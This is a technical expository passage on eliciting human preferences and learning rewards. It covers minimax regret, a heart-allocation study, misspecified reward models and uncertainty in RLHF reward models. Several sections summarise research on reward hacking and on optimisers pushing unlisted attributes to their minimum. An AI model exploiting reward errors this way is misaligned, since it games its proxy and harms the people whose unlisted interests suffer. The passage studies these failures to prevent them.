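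When there are only a handful of candidate policies, asking the person to rank them by their event counts is probably the best place to start. This becomes impractical with hundreds of policies or a dozen kinds of event. A program would then have to ask about one feature at a time, with a few policy comparisons to check that the answers lead to behaviour the person wants.

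## Learning the preferences in full or only enough for one decision

A program that stops as soon as it can certify a policy may have learned little about the rewards. Suppose the robot's manager says that c is at least 2. Slow is then the best of the three policies whatever the exact value, so its max regret is 0 and the interview ends after one question. Later, a software update adds a fourth policy, Careful, which makes 9 deliveries and 1 scratch and is worth 9 − c. Careful is better than Slow only if c is below 3. Since c could be anywhere between 2 and 4, Slow's max regret is now 1, and the program can no longer tell which policy is best.

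The program could instead have kept asking questions until it had a close estimate of c. Five midpoint questions narrow the interval's width from 4 to 0.125, so its midpoint is within 0.07 of the true value. When Careful becomes available, the program can choose between it and Slow without another question. The two policies differ by one scratch, so a wrong choice would lose less than 0.07 of a delivery.

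### When the available policies change

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue for learning the preferences in full, even though this takes a longer interview. They wanted to know how people weigh the aims of the US system for allocating donor hearts. The feasible policies in that system change with the supply of donors, the patients and clinical practice. A regret bound compares a policy only with the others available at the time, so in general it does not hold for a new set of policies.

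A bound on the error in the preference weights does limit the loss, whichever options are available. Let u be the vector of true weights, û its estimate, and x the vector of an option's outcomes, all scaled to length 1. If û is within a distance ε of u, then |x · û − x · u| ≤ ε for every x. Choosing the best available option under û therefore loses at most 2ε, by the same argument as for the uniform bound on reward errors.

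The manager's answer that c is at least 2 also holds after the update, so the program can add Careful to its list and recompute minimax regret. The result is 1/2, from choosing Slow and Careful with equal probability, and asking whether c is at most 3 would reduce it to 0. The short interview and its follow-up take two questions in total, compared with five for the long interview, but the manager has to be available again. Neither interview would help if Careful also made a loud noise, because nobody has asked the manager how much noise matters.

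### How many questions each goal requires

For some kinds of preference, learning them in full takes far more questions than learning enough for one decision. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) compares the two goals for auctions in which buyers bid on bundles of items. In one example, a buyer will pay $1 for any bundle that contains a pair of shoes, and also for one secret bundle made up of a single shoe from each pair. Learning this buyer's preferences in full means guessing the secret bundle, which takes about half a million questions on average with 20 pairs. But dividing the shoes between two such buyers only requires giving each of them a pair.

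When preferences are a weighted sum of d features, there is less to learn. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that learning the weights to within ε takes at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) comparisons in the worst case. About (1/ε)^(d−1) weight vectors can be spaced so far apart that no single estimate is within ε of two of them. Each comparison has three answers (the first option, the second, or a tie), so Q comparisons can produce at most 3^Q sequences of answers. If there are fewer sequences than vectors, two vectors produce the same answers, and the estimate is more than ε away from at least one of them. For six weights and ε = 0.05, the minimum is roughly 14 comparisons, ignoring a constant that the proof leaves open.

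The same counting argument applies to a single decision, but the minimum number of questions no longer depends on how precisely the rewards must be learned. To pick the best of N policies with yes-or-no questions, a program needs at least log₂ N answers in the worst case. That means two answers for the robot's original three policies, and 13 for the roughly 6,100 nondominated policies that Regan and Boutilier found on average with eight unknown rewards. Real interviews usually need more questions than these minimums. Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* that when each option is a set drawn from n items, and its value is the sum of its items' unknown values, n² comparisons (up to logarithmic factors) are enough to find the best option exactly.

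Without the assumption of a weighted sum, even one decision can take too many questions. A utility function is monotone if improving one objective never makes an outcome worse. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that finding the best outcome for two people with arbitrary monotone utilities takes a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. In their hard case, each candidate outcome does equally well on half of the objectives and scores zero on the rest, which gives 184,756 candidates for 20 objectives. Each person accepts some candidates and rejects others in no particular pattern, and the program must find one that both accept. The theorem is a good reason to assume some structure in general, but a weak one in the heart study, where six objectives give only 20 candidates.

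### Asking about the transplant system as a whole

US transplant authorities rank lung patients by a weighted score and are considering the same for hearts. To set the weights, they ask people which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should count for more when all else is equal. Some researchers have instead asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney.

Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone who puts the sickest patients first may want to save as many years of life as possible, but a very sick patient may live only briefly after the operation. To answer well, they would have to predict how a priority rule affects thousands of later allocations. A computer can estimate those effects by simulation, and the person can then judge the results. Shao and colleagues' comparisons of whole policies have the same advantage.

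Each question in the heart study therefore shows two profiles of the whole system. A profile gives the life years gained per donor heart, the one-year survival rate on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a heart within a year, and the average distance a heart travels. It also gives the transplant rates for patients from poor communities and for patients whose blood type or antibodies make them hard to match. In one example, the second profile gains 0.7 more life years per heart and prevents 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer patients from poor communities receive a heart. These hypothetical profiles need not be achievable, because the weights are meant to stay useful when the achievable outcomes change.

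### Cutting planes, then sieving

The interview has two phases. In the first, the program keeps the set of weights consistent with the answers so far, as a minimax-regret program would, but does not consider any policies.

1. Find the analytic centre of the set, a point well away from all its boundaries.
2. Find the direction in which the weights are most uncertain around that centre.
3. Construct two profiles that differ in this direction but would be equally good if the centre were the true weights, and ask which one the person prefers.
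4. Remove the weights that contradict the answer. Repeat until the set is small enough, or for at most 30 questions.

Each answer gives a cutting plane, a flat boundary that removes part of the set. With one unknown, the analytic centre of an interval is its midpoint, so for the robot this phase would repeatedly halve the range of c.

Cutting planes work quickly at first but can stall at high precision, with no limit known in advance on how many questions they need. The second phase therefore adapts a sieving algorithm that Cohen-Addad and colleagues designed to find the best item in a fixed set. Zilberstein and colleagues can use it to find weights because, among all profiles of length 1, the one a person likes best points in the same direction as that person's weights. The program starts with millions of profiles spread over all possible directions and removes those that the first phase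 has ruled out. It then repeats three steps until few profiles remain.

1. Draw a small random sample of the remaining profiles, add the current favourite, and have the person sort them through pairwise comparisons.
2. Make the top profile the new favourite.
3. Remove every profile that cannot beat it, given the answers so far.

The third step needs no questions because, as in interactive value iteration, some answers imply others. Each round of the basic sieving algorithm removes at least half of the profiles on average, so the expected number of questions is at most on the order of d² · log²(1/ε) · log(d · log(1/ε)), plus those from the first phase.

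*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives a method that comes closer to the minimum, using on the order of d · log(d/ε) questions. It also shows why the program should choose the comparisons itself. When they arrive at random, the program can often learn to predict a person's answers, but for many distributions it can't recover the weights, even if every answer is correct.

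In simulations with six weights, the two-phase method needed about as many questions as Ge and colleagues' method and was less sensitive to inaccurate answers. It needed fewer questions than either phase alone or minimax regret. The comparison with minimax regret provides little evidence about choosing a policy, though, because Zilberstein and colleagues had adapted minimax regret to recover the weights, by treating every profile of length 1 as an available option. The max regret of an estimate is then half the square of its largest possible distance from the true weights, so learning the weights to within 0.05 means reducing max regret to 0.00125. A program that only had to choose among a few policies could usually stop much sooner.

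### The participants and their weights

The 26 people who completed the interview came from academic communities. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 people, nearly half of those who started, gave up after an average of 8.3 questions. More than half of those who finished had a doctorate, and 16 were 35 or younger. The study does not report how many were patients or transplant staff.

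Each participant then answered ten more comparisons, chosen at random. The learned weights matched 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding those that participants called too close to decide. Most of the mismatches involved options with nearly equal utility under these weights. With a margin of 0.1 in utility, agreement rose to 91.2%.

People may have preferences that no weighted sum can express, and a language model might be able to infer these from people's explanations of their choices. For the thirteen participants who had explained at least one choice, the weights alone correctly predicted 82.3% of the answers. Three language models that read the earlier answers and explanations predicted between 64.6% and 73.1%, or between 72.3% and 79.2% when they also received the weights. Using the language models only where the weights gave a narrow margin did not beat the weights alone either.

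The comparison covers only 130 answers, so the gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is just four answers. Two of the three models were also small. The comparison suggests that a weighted sum is adequate here, but a better model of these preferences may well exist.

### Combining several people's preferences

Zilberstein and colleagues combine the participants' preferences by averaging their weights. The average of weighted sums is a weighted sum with the average weights, so the policy that is best under those weights also maximises the participants' total utility. If each person's estimated weights are within ε of their true weights, the average estimate is within ε of the true average.

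Averaging preferences requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the result. Suppose one robot manager has c = 0 and another has c = 3. If a delivery is always worth 1, the average c is 1.5 and Medium is best. If each manager's weights for deliveries and scratches must instead add up to 1, they are (1, 0) and (1/4, 3/4), which average to (5/8, 3/8). This is equivalent to c = 0.6, so Fast is best. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that averaging requires a common scale but do not report whether another scale would change their results. An average can also hide disagreement. The mean weight on transplants for hard-to-match patients was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

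Combining people's preferences does not always require learning their weights in full. Suppose one manager has said that c is at most 2/3, which certifies Fast, and another has said that c is at least 2, which certifies Slow. Their average c must then lie between 1 and 7/3, and Medium has a max regret of only 1/3 on that range. One answer from each manager is therefore enough to find a nearly optimal compromise, provided we keep the intervals for c and not just the two recommendations.

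A group may also prefer a policy that everyone can accept to the one with the highest average utility. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study how to find such a policy by proposing random mixtures of options and asking each person only whether a mixture is acceptable. Suppose a tenant with c = 3 accepts only policies worth at least 5.25 to them, and a courier firm with c = 0.5 accepts only policies worth at least 6.75 to it. The tenant would reject Medium, which is worth 5 to them, and the firm would reject Slow, which is worth 6 to it. Both would accept running Medium with probability 0.6 and Slow otherwise, which is worth 5.4 to the tenant and 6.9 to the firm. If the program proposes this mixture, their two answers show that it is acceptable to both, even though the program knows neither value of c.

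Their algorithm learns a person's requirements in detail only when that person rejects a proposal. In the worst case, the number of questions still has to grow in proportion to the number of people. But in a very large group with few options, a randomised version needs to learn the detailed requirements of only a small fraction of the people.

### What the optimised policy achieved

Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to optimise a policy for allocating hearts. They computed the best allocation for January to March 2019, knowing every future donor and patient, then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without that knowledge. They tested the network in a simulation based on historical records from April to December 2019, comparing it with policies including the current US rules and a greedy policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most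 life years.

| | Mean weight | Current rules | Greedy | Optimised | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
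| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The competitive ratio is a policy's utility divided by that of the best allocation in hindsight. A real policy can't see the future, so 0.95 is a strong result. The current rules score 0.66 when judged by the average preferences of 26 people, which the experts who wrote the rules were not trying to maximise. The score therefore does not mean that the rules achieve two-thirds of what is medically possible.

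The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 1 to every policy's utility would raise the two ratios to 0.89 and 0.98, but the differences from the best allocation would still be 0.158 for the current rules and 0.025 for the optimised policy.

The greedy policy reaches 0.92 without using any of the participants' answers. It achieves all but about a twelfth of the optimised policy's gain over the current rules, and the rest comes mostly from higher transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups. The life years are estimates from a statistical model. Both new policies use such predictions to choose patients, so prediction errors may make the policies look better than they are. The study did not ask participants whether they preferred the optimised policy to the current one.

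### Questions that do not affect the decision

Defenders of minimax regret can reply that most applications need only one decision, and that learning every weight requires questions whose answers do not affect that decision, which Regan and Boutilier set out to avoid. The heart results partly support this. Survival on the waiting list has the second-largest weight, but survival differs by at most 0.3 percentage points among the four allocations, which changes utility by less than 0.002. Learning this weight precisely made almost no difference to the comparison, though it could matter if new treatments or policies changed survival more.

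Choosing between the current rules and the optimised policy requires even less information. The optimised policy is better on every objective except distance. The study's scales run from 5 to 22 life years and from 0 to 1,000 miles. On these scales, a person would prefer the optimised policy unless they gave distance more than about 2.7 times the weight of life years. One well-chosen question could probably settle this for most people.

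However, the optimised policy had to be found first. Once the weights are known, finding it is an ordinary planning problem, and the program can use any suitable optimiser. The exact minimax-regret methods would be far too slow for a system with thousands of patients, so learning the weights in full can save computation even when it requires extra questions.

Other researchers have also chosen questions to help with the decision. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that focuses on the policies that could still be optimal. In a small example, it solves the task with two questions, while a method that learns the reward evenly needs four. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) chooses its questions using distances between reward functions, a family of measures that includes EPIC.

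A system can also wait to learn more about a person's preferences until a new task requires it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a system that performs different tasks in turn for the same person, acting on its current estimate of their reward function. If its reward on a task is more than ε below the best possible, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, and the system rules out reward functions that contradict the demonstration. If the reward function has d unknowns, the system makes at most 2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε) such mistakes, however many tasks it performs. For six unknowns and ε = 0.05, that is about 440. In the worst case, any method makes at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) mistakes.

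This approach could suit the parcel robot, where a mistake causes a few scratches or late parcels. It is a poor fit for heart transplants, because each mistake would harm patients before anyone corrected it. Asking each participant 40 questions beforehand is a small burden by comparison, especially if the weights will guide several revisions of the rules.

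## When answers are wrong or the true reward was ruled out from the start

Every regret certificate assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set. If it isn't, the certificate is still correct for the rewards in the set, but it doesn't bound the policy's regret under the true reward.

Suppose the true penalty for a scratch is 0.8, but the robot's manager misreads a question and says that c is at least 2. Slow is optimal for every c from 2 to 4, so the program certifies it at zero regret and stops. At the true penalty, Slow is worth 6 and Medium is worth 7.2, so the actual regret is 1.2.

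A manager who answers correctly can lose even more. Suppose c is 2.5 and the manager says that it is at least 2. The program again certifies Slow at zero regret. But the designer left doorways out of the model. A slow robot blocks a doorway a discounted total of five times, and each time lowers the true reward by 1. Slow is therefore worth 1, while Medium, which never blocks the doorway, is worth 5.5, so the manager loses 4.5 by choosing Slow.

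The program gets no warning in either interview, because it avoids unnecessary questions and so rarely returns to anything it has settled. If it kept asking midpoint questions after the wrong answer, they would all lie between 2 and 4, so no reply could contradict the earlier one. The manager would say that c is at most 3, then 2.5, then 2.25. A long run of answers in the same direction suggests that an earlier bound was wrong, but it also happens when c is just above 2. The doorway interview lacks even this hint, because all of the manager's answers are true.

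### Random mistakes

The program could protect against wrong answers by adding a margin, for example by recording only that c is at least 1.5 when the manager says that it is at least 2. It would then recommend Slow with probability 4/5 and Medium with probability 1/5, with a minimax regret of 0.4 instead of 0. This margin is too small to cover an error of 1.2, and wider margins limit what the program can learn. A midpoint question with margin m shrinks an interval of width w to w/2 + m, so the interval never becomes narrower than 2m. With a margin of 0.5, an interval centred on the break-even point at 2/3 leaves a minimax regret of at least 0.75, however many midpoint questions the program asks.

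Repeating questions also helps. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, asking three times and taking the majority reduces this to 2.8%. This takes about 2.2 times as many questions on average, since the third is needed only when the first two answers disagree. But an interview with 60 different questions, about as many as the dementia-prompting problem needed, would still have an 82% chance of at least one wrong majority. Repetition doesn't help if the manager misunderstands the question the same way each time.

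A Bayesian program treats any answer as possibly wrong. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior on c and assumes a 10% error rate. After the manager says that c is at least 2, there is still a 10% chance that c is lower. Slow is still the best choice, with an expected loss of 0.13. If the manager independently gives the same answer again, the chance falls to 1.2% and the expected loss to 0.016. However, the program can't guarantee a small loss, because Slow could still lose as much as 4.

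The program also needs a realistic error rate, and people make more mistakes when two options are close. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for noisy comparisons, gives the probability of choosing A over B as

1/(1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

A manager with c = 0.8 would then choose Slow over Medium 23% of the time. The formula depends on the scale of the rewards, so someone has to estimate how large a difference in deliveries people notice.

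### Answers about long-term value

Some mistakes are consistently in the same direction. Suppose the model includes a reward for reaching the lift, the true value of this reward is 0, and the robot takes the lift once for each delivery. The manager sets the reward to 0.5 because a delivery usually follows. If we ignore the small difference in discounting, each delivery now counts as 1.5. At c = 0.8, Fast scores 11.8 and Medium 11.2, so the program picks Fast and loses 0.4.

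The program could instead ask for advice that accounts for later events. In *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018), a user watches the current minimax-regret policy and points out what it should have done in a given state. The program takes this to mean that the suggested action has at least as high a long-term value as the policy's action, assuming the robot acts optimally afterwards. The 2009 subproblem already contains these long-term values, so the advice adds one more constraint to it.

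This makes the computation harder. The best continuation depends on the unknown reward, so the set of rewards consistent with the advice may not be convex, and the program can't just check the set's corners. The user also has to judge the consequences correctly.

Benavent and Zanuttini also tested advice that names the outcome the user hopes for. For example, a driver tells a navigation device to take a longer road because it passes a canyon. A device told only the preferred turn might return to the shorter road at the first chance, whereas one told about the canyon would stay on the longer road until the driver has seen it.

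Their main experiment used 50 simulations on random MDPs with 20 to 50 states. Two thirds of the states had unknown rewards between −1,000 and 1,000, and simulated users gave correct advice for ten rounds. Regan and Boutilier's bound queries reduced max regret much further than advice, but advice reduced regret under the user's true reward more quickly. A program can therefore have a good policy while its max regret is still high, or lower its max regret without improving the policy much.

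Max regret was higher after advice than with no advice. This is odd, because correct advice only removes reward functions from the feasible set. The study measured the two kinds of regret from different starting states, which may partly explain the result.

The experiments also compared gradual advice with comments on the whole first policy at once. On the random MDPs, fewer than ten rounds of gradual advice worked better than an average of 17 suggested actions given together, and gradual advice also did better on small grids. But it did badly in a diamond-shaped problem where the reward depended on which of many routes the robot took, because the selection rules rarely led to questions about places off the current route. Naming hoped-for outcomes all at once worked very well there. None of these tests included a user who gave bad advice.

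### Preferences that change during the interview

The feasible set combines all the answers as if they described one reward function. Suppose c is 0.8 during the first two questions of the earlier midpoint interview, then rises to 2.5 after a tenant complains about the floor. The manager truthfully gives the same third answer, that c is more than 0.5, so the program again certifies its mixture of Fast and Medium at a max regret of 1/3. Under the manager's new preferences, this mixture loses 7/3 compared with Slow.

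The program could repeat the questions behind its most important bounds and discard answers that no longer hold. This makes the interview longer and the feasible set larger. Someone must also decide which preferences should count, since the manager may be less angry about the complaint next week.

A person may also have no settled preference before the first question. The executives whose bids followed their social security numbers could then have given consistent answers based on that arbitrary starting point. Consistency within one interview is therefore weak evidence that c existed beforehand. Interviewing the manager twice, once starting from a high c and once from a low one, would show how much the starting point matters. If the results differ, the feasible set should include both, and the program may be unable to meet its tolerance.

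### Features missing from the model

Even the most careful answers would not have revealed the blocked doorway. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such gaps in a reward function to those in employment and business contracts, which leave things out because listing every circumstance is impossible or too costly. It recommends that designers plan for a lasting difference between the specified reward and what people want.

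The harm an omission can do depends on what the system can trade away. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. A robot's reward includes only some of these attributes, and limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further to gain more of something the reward includes.

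They prove that the person's utility eventually falls to or below any chosen level, whatever incomplete reward the robot receives, under two conditions.

1. For every utility level, the feasible states at or above it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
2. An unmentioned attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

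If the first condition fails, at least one combination of incomplete reward and optimisation path avoids this collapse. One way to satisfy the condition is through diminishing returns, where the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows. The proof also requires utility and resource use to add up across attributes, and each unit of an attribute to use more than some positive minimum of resources.

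One of their examples is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. A system that optimises only the first two might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best possible state, with a utility of 20. If none can fall below zero, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, with a utility of 14.1. An early test would show an improvement, although the final state is worse than the start. The harm the parcel robot can do is limited because it has only three policies.

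One remedy is to leave unchanged everything the reward doesn't mention. Any gain in the specified reward is then a real gain, if the specified part is right. But it is hard to make a robot preserve things nobody has listed. A designer could penalise the parcel robot for spending more time anywhere than the human couriers did. This would discourage it from blocking the doorway, but also from waiting harmlessly in an empty corridor.

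The other remedy is to let the person revise the reward while the robot works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot can do arbitrary harm between checks, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources, each small step can be an improvement, as long as the reward covers the attributes the person currently cares about most and the world changes slowly compared with how often the person checks. If the robot also keeps the attributes missing from the reward unchanged, this method leads to the best state, under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and resource functions. The person must be able to observe all the relevant attributes, including those missing from the reward, and must always be able to change the reward.

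### Wrong assumptions about behaviour

A program that learns from an operator's driving assumes some link between what the operator wants and what the operator does. If the operator drives slowly because the joystick is stiff, the program infers that c is at least 2 and makes the same mistake as it did with the wrong answer.

Skalse and Abate, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study the three most common assumptions about how people choose actions: that they act optimally, that they choose better actions more often but not always, and that they balance reward against randomness. Under the second and third assumptions, arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Under all three, if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can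 be about as far from the true one, by the STARC distance, as a typical random reward.

Potential shaping explains the problem with the discount factor. Suppose the operator's discount factor is 0.95 but the program assumes 0.949. Giving the lift a potential of 1,000 has no effect on behaviour at one of these values, but at the other it adds about one unit of reward to each step that ends at the lift. The operator's behaviour can't rule out such a reward function, and the robot may optimise it by going to the lift repeatedly.

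These results apply when the reward function can take almost any form. If the only unknown is a scratch penalty between 0 and 4, the lift can't receive a huge potential, so a small error in the discount factor does much less damage. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in this way, but this helps only if the true reward remains among them. Under the second assumption, misjudging how consistently people choose better actions is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

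Collecting more of the same behaviour may not reveal which assumption is wrong. As Skalse and Abate note, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that one data set isn't enough to identify both the reward and the link between reward and behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations. Asking the manager directly about scratches would provide separate evidence, but it would take the manager's time and add another possible source of error.

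### Reward models learned from human comparisons

Developers of language models also learn rewards from people's answers, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to score the preferred response higher, typically using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

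Responding to a prompt is a single-step MDP if we treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that most reward models give one estimate for each response and leave out the uncertainty that comes from limited data. These models don't provide a feasible set of reward functions, so the developer can't calculate max regret and compare it with a tolerance.

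The usual substitute is accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. A reward model with high accuracy can still lead to large regret. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, and the reward model ranks them perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 99.8%, but a language model that fully optimises the score will give the worst response.

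Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They attribute it mainly to the policy's responses shifting during training towards ones on which the reward model had little data. The Mirage reward worked the same way.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained model

A perfectly accurate reward model can also make training slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this happens when the scores of likely responses are too close together. They measure the spread of scores by the reward variance, after putting all the reward models on the same scale. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. Gradual training therefore depends on the size of the differences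 between rewards, whereas a planner that solves the problem exactly needs only the right ranking.

They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five new reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and responses from a standard data set. A sixth reward model ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave the responses similar scores.

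| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on standard data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on standard data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first few epochs (passes through the training prompts), some learned reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, however, the true reward stopped rising sooner under the learned models than when it was trained on directly, and sometimes fell. Inaccurate reward models with high variance are therefore useful only for a short time.

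*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested the connection on a larger scale, using a benchmark in which reward models must pick the one correct response out of four. For 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly with performance in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several responses (16 here) and the reward model picks one. The paper also trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Higher-scoring reward models produced better language models at the low end of the benchmark, but the gains soon levelled off, and reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some top-scoring reward models barely helped when they came from a different family of base models than the language model.

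Two other studies found that how reward models are tested matters. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained language models with 17 reward models and compared the results with two multilingual benchmarks, M-RewardBench and CARE. *R-Align* (2026) took reward models that write out their reasoning and compared their ordinary accuracy with a score that also checks the reasoning.

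| Measure of the reward model | What it was compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 performance | 0.87 |
| Accuracy on standard data (Razin and colleagues) | Gain in true reward after one epoch | −0.51 |
| Reward variance (Razin and colleagues) | Gain in true reward after one epoch | 0.83 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged (Razin and colleagues) | Gain in true reward after one epoch | 0.94 |
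| M-RewardBench accuracy | Quality after RLHF | Below 0.32 in size |
| CARE accuracy | Quality after RLHF | Above 0.77 |
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (R-Align) | Quality after RLHF | 0.37 |
| Accuracy with reasoning checked (R-Align) | Quality after RLHF | 0.95 |

The negative correlation comes from only six reward models, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In the R-Align study, all accuracies fell between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range to separate the reward models well. Together, the results suggest that accuracy is useful for choosing among ordinary responses, but that a developer who plans to train on the scores needs a test that matches the language model and its task. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar case for tests built around individual users' preferences.

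### Keeping reward uncertainty in the calculation

Several recent methods give each response a range or distribution of rewards. The common approach, which Nabail and colleagues also used for robot arms, is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula for lowering the score of an uncertain response:

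adjusted reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

The average is over the possible rewards r, and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the ordinary mean, while a β near zero gives the lowest score in the ensemble. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6. At β = 1 the adjusted reward is 0.18, and at β = 0.1 it is −0.84. The bell-curve version gives −2.96 at β = 0.1, lower than any of the ten scores. The paper is purely theoretical. Hahami and colleagues stress that the adjustment works only if the disagreement reflects real uncertainty, and they cite earlier evidence that members of an ensemble can make the same errors.

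*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to set the width of its reward intervals from held-out data, and uses the intervals during training. Conformal methods can guarantee how often an interval contains the right answer, but generally only for cases like those in the held-out data. Training changes the policy's responses, so a developer would have to recheck the intervals on the new ones.

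*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement within an ensemble with disagreement among human annotators. The method reduced incidents of reward hacking, where a system exploits errors in its reward, by up to 93.6% compared with nine alternatives. The tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots, not language models.

### What carries over from elicitation

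The idea that reward errors matter only where policies differ also applies well to language models. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on standard data but inaccurate on the language model's own responses were poor for training and tended to cause reward hacking. Developers should therefore collect comparisons of responses that the current model, or a plausible improved one, would give. This is the reasoning behind the current-solution rule.

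The minimax-regret criterion could also apply to small choices, such as picking one of a few candidate responses scored by several reward models. The cautious scoring rules resemble maximin, so they can reject a response that scores close to the best candidate under every reward model.

The certificate does not apply here, because a program can compare 16 responses under an ensemble of ten reward models, but it can't find the best of all possible responses under every reward function consistent with the data. The ensemble is only a small sample of those functions, and the true reward may be unlike any of them. Max regret over the ensemble is therefore useful as a warning, but a low value doesn't guarantee low regret under the true reward.

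### Checks before relying on the result

The easiest check is to look for contradictions. The program gives each answer a slack, the amount by which the reward may violate it, and uses a linear program to minimise the total slack. If the total is above zero, no reward function fits all the answers. Because the answers in an efficient interview seldom contradict each other, the program should add a few questions that overlap with earlier ones. After the manager wrongly says that c is at least 2, it could ask, "Would you accept one scratch in exchange for 1.5 more deliveries?" A manager with c = 0.8 says yes, which implies that c is at most 1.5, so the total slack is 0.5. This shows that at least one answer is wrong, but the program has to ask again to find out which.

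It can also remove each answer in turn and recompute the max regret. Without the manager's only answer, Slow's max regret rises from 0 to 4. The certificate depends heavily on that answer, so the question is worth repeating.

Another check is to leave some comparisons out when building the feasible set and see whether the set predicts them. If 20 independent predictions are all correct, we can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar questions is below 14%. For a learned reward model, the held-out comparisons should include new responses from the trained language model. *RewardUQ* suggests counting the cases where the reward model is confident but wrong. It calls a prediction confident when the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap, for example 1.5 to 2.5 and 0.7 to 1.3. A developer can also check the probabilities that the intervals imply. Under the Bradley-Terry formula,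 the intervals in this example imply that people prefer the first response between 55% and 86% of the time.

Held-out questions about deliveries and scratches would not reveal the blocked doorway, because the manager's answers would all fit the model. The manager has to watch the robot work, preferably under both Slow and its closest rival, for long enough to see the consequences of each policy. Even then, rare problems may not appear. Changing the reward after every demonstration also brings back trial-and-error design and the risk of overfitting that Booth and colleagues describe. The final policy therefore needs to be tested in situations that nobody used to adjust the reward.

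If the manager watches both and prefers Medium because of the doorway, the designer can add the penalty for blocking it as a new unknown. If that penalty is between 0 and 2 and c is still between 2 and 4, Slow's max regret rises from 0 to 10, and the designer has to continue the interview.
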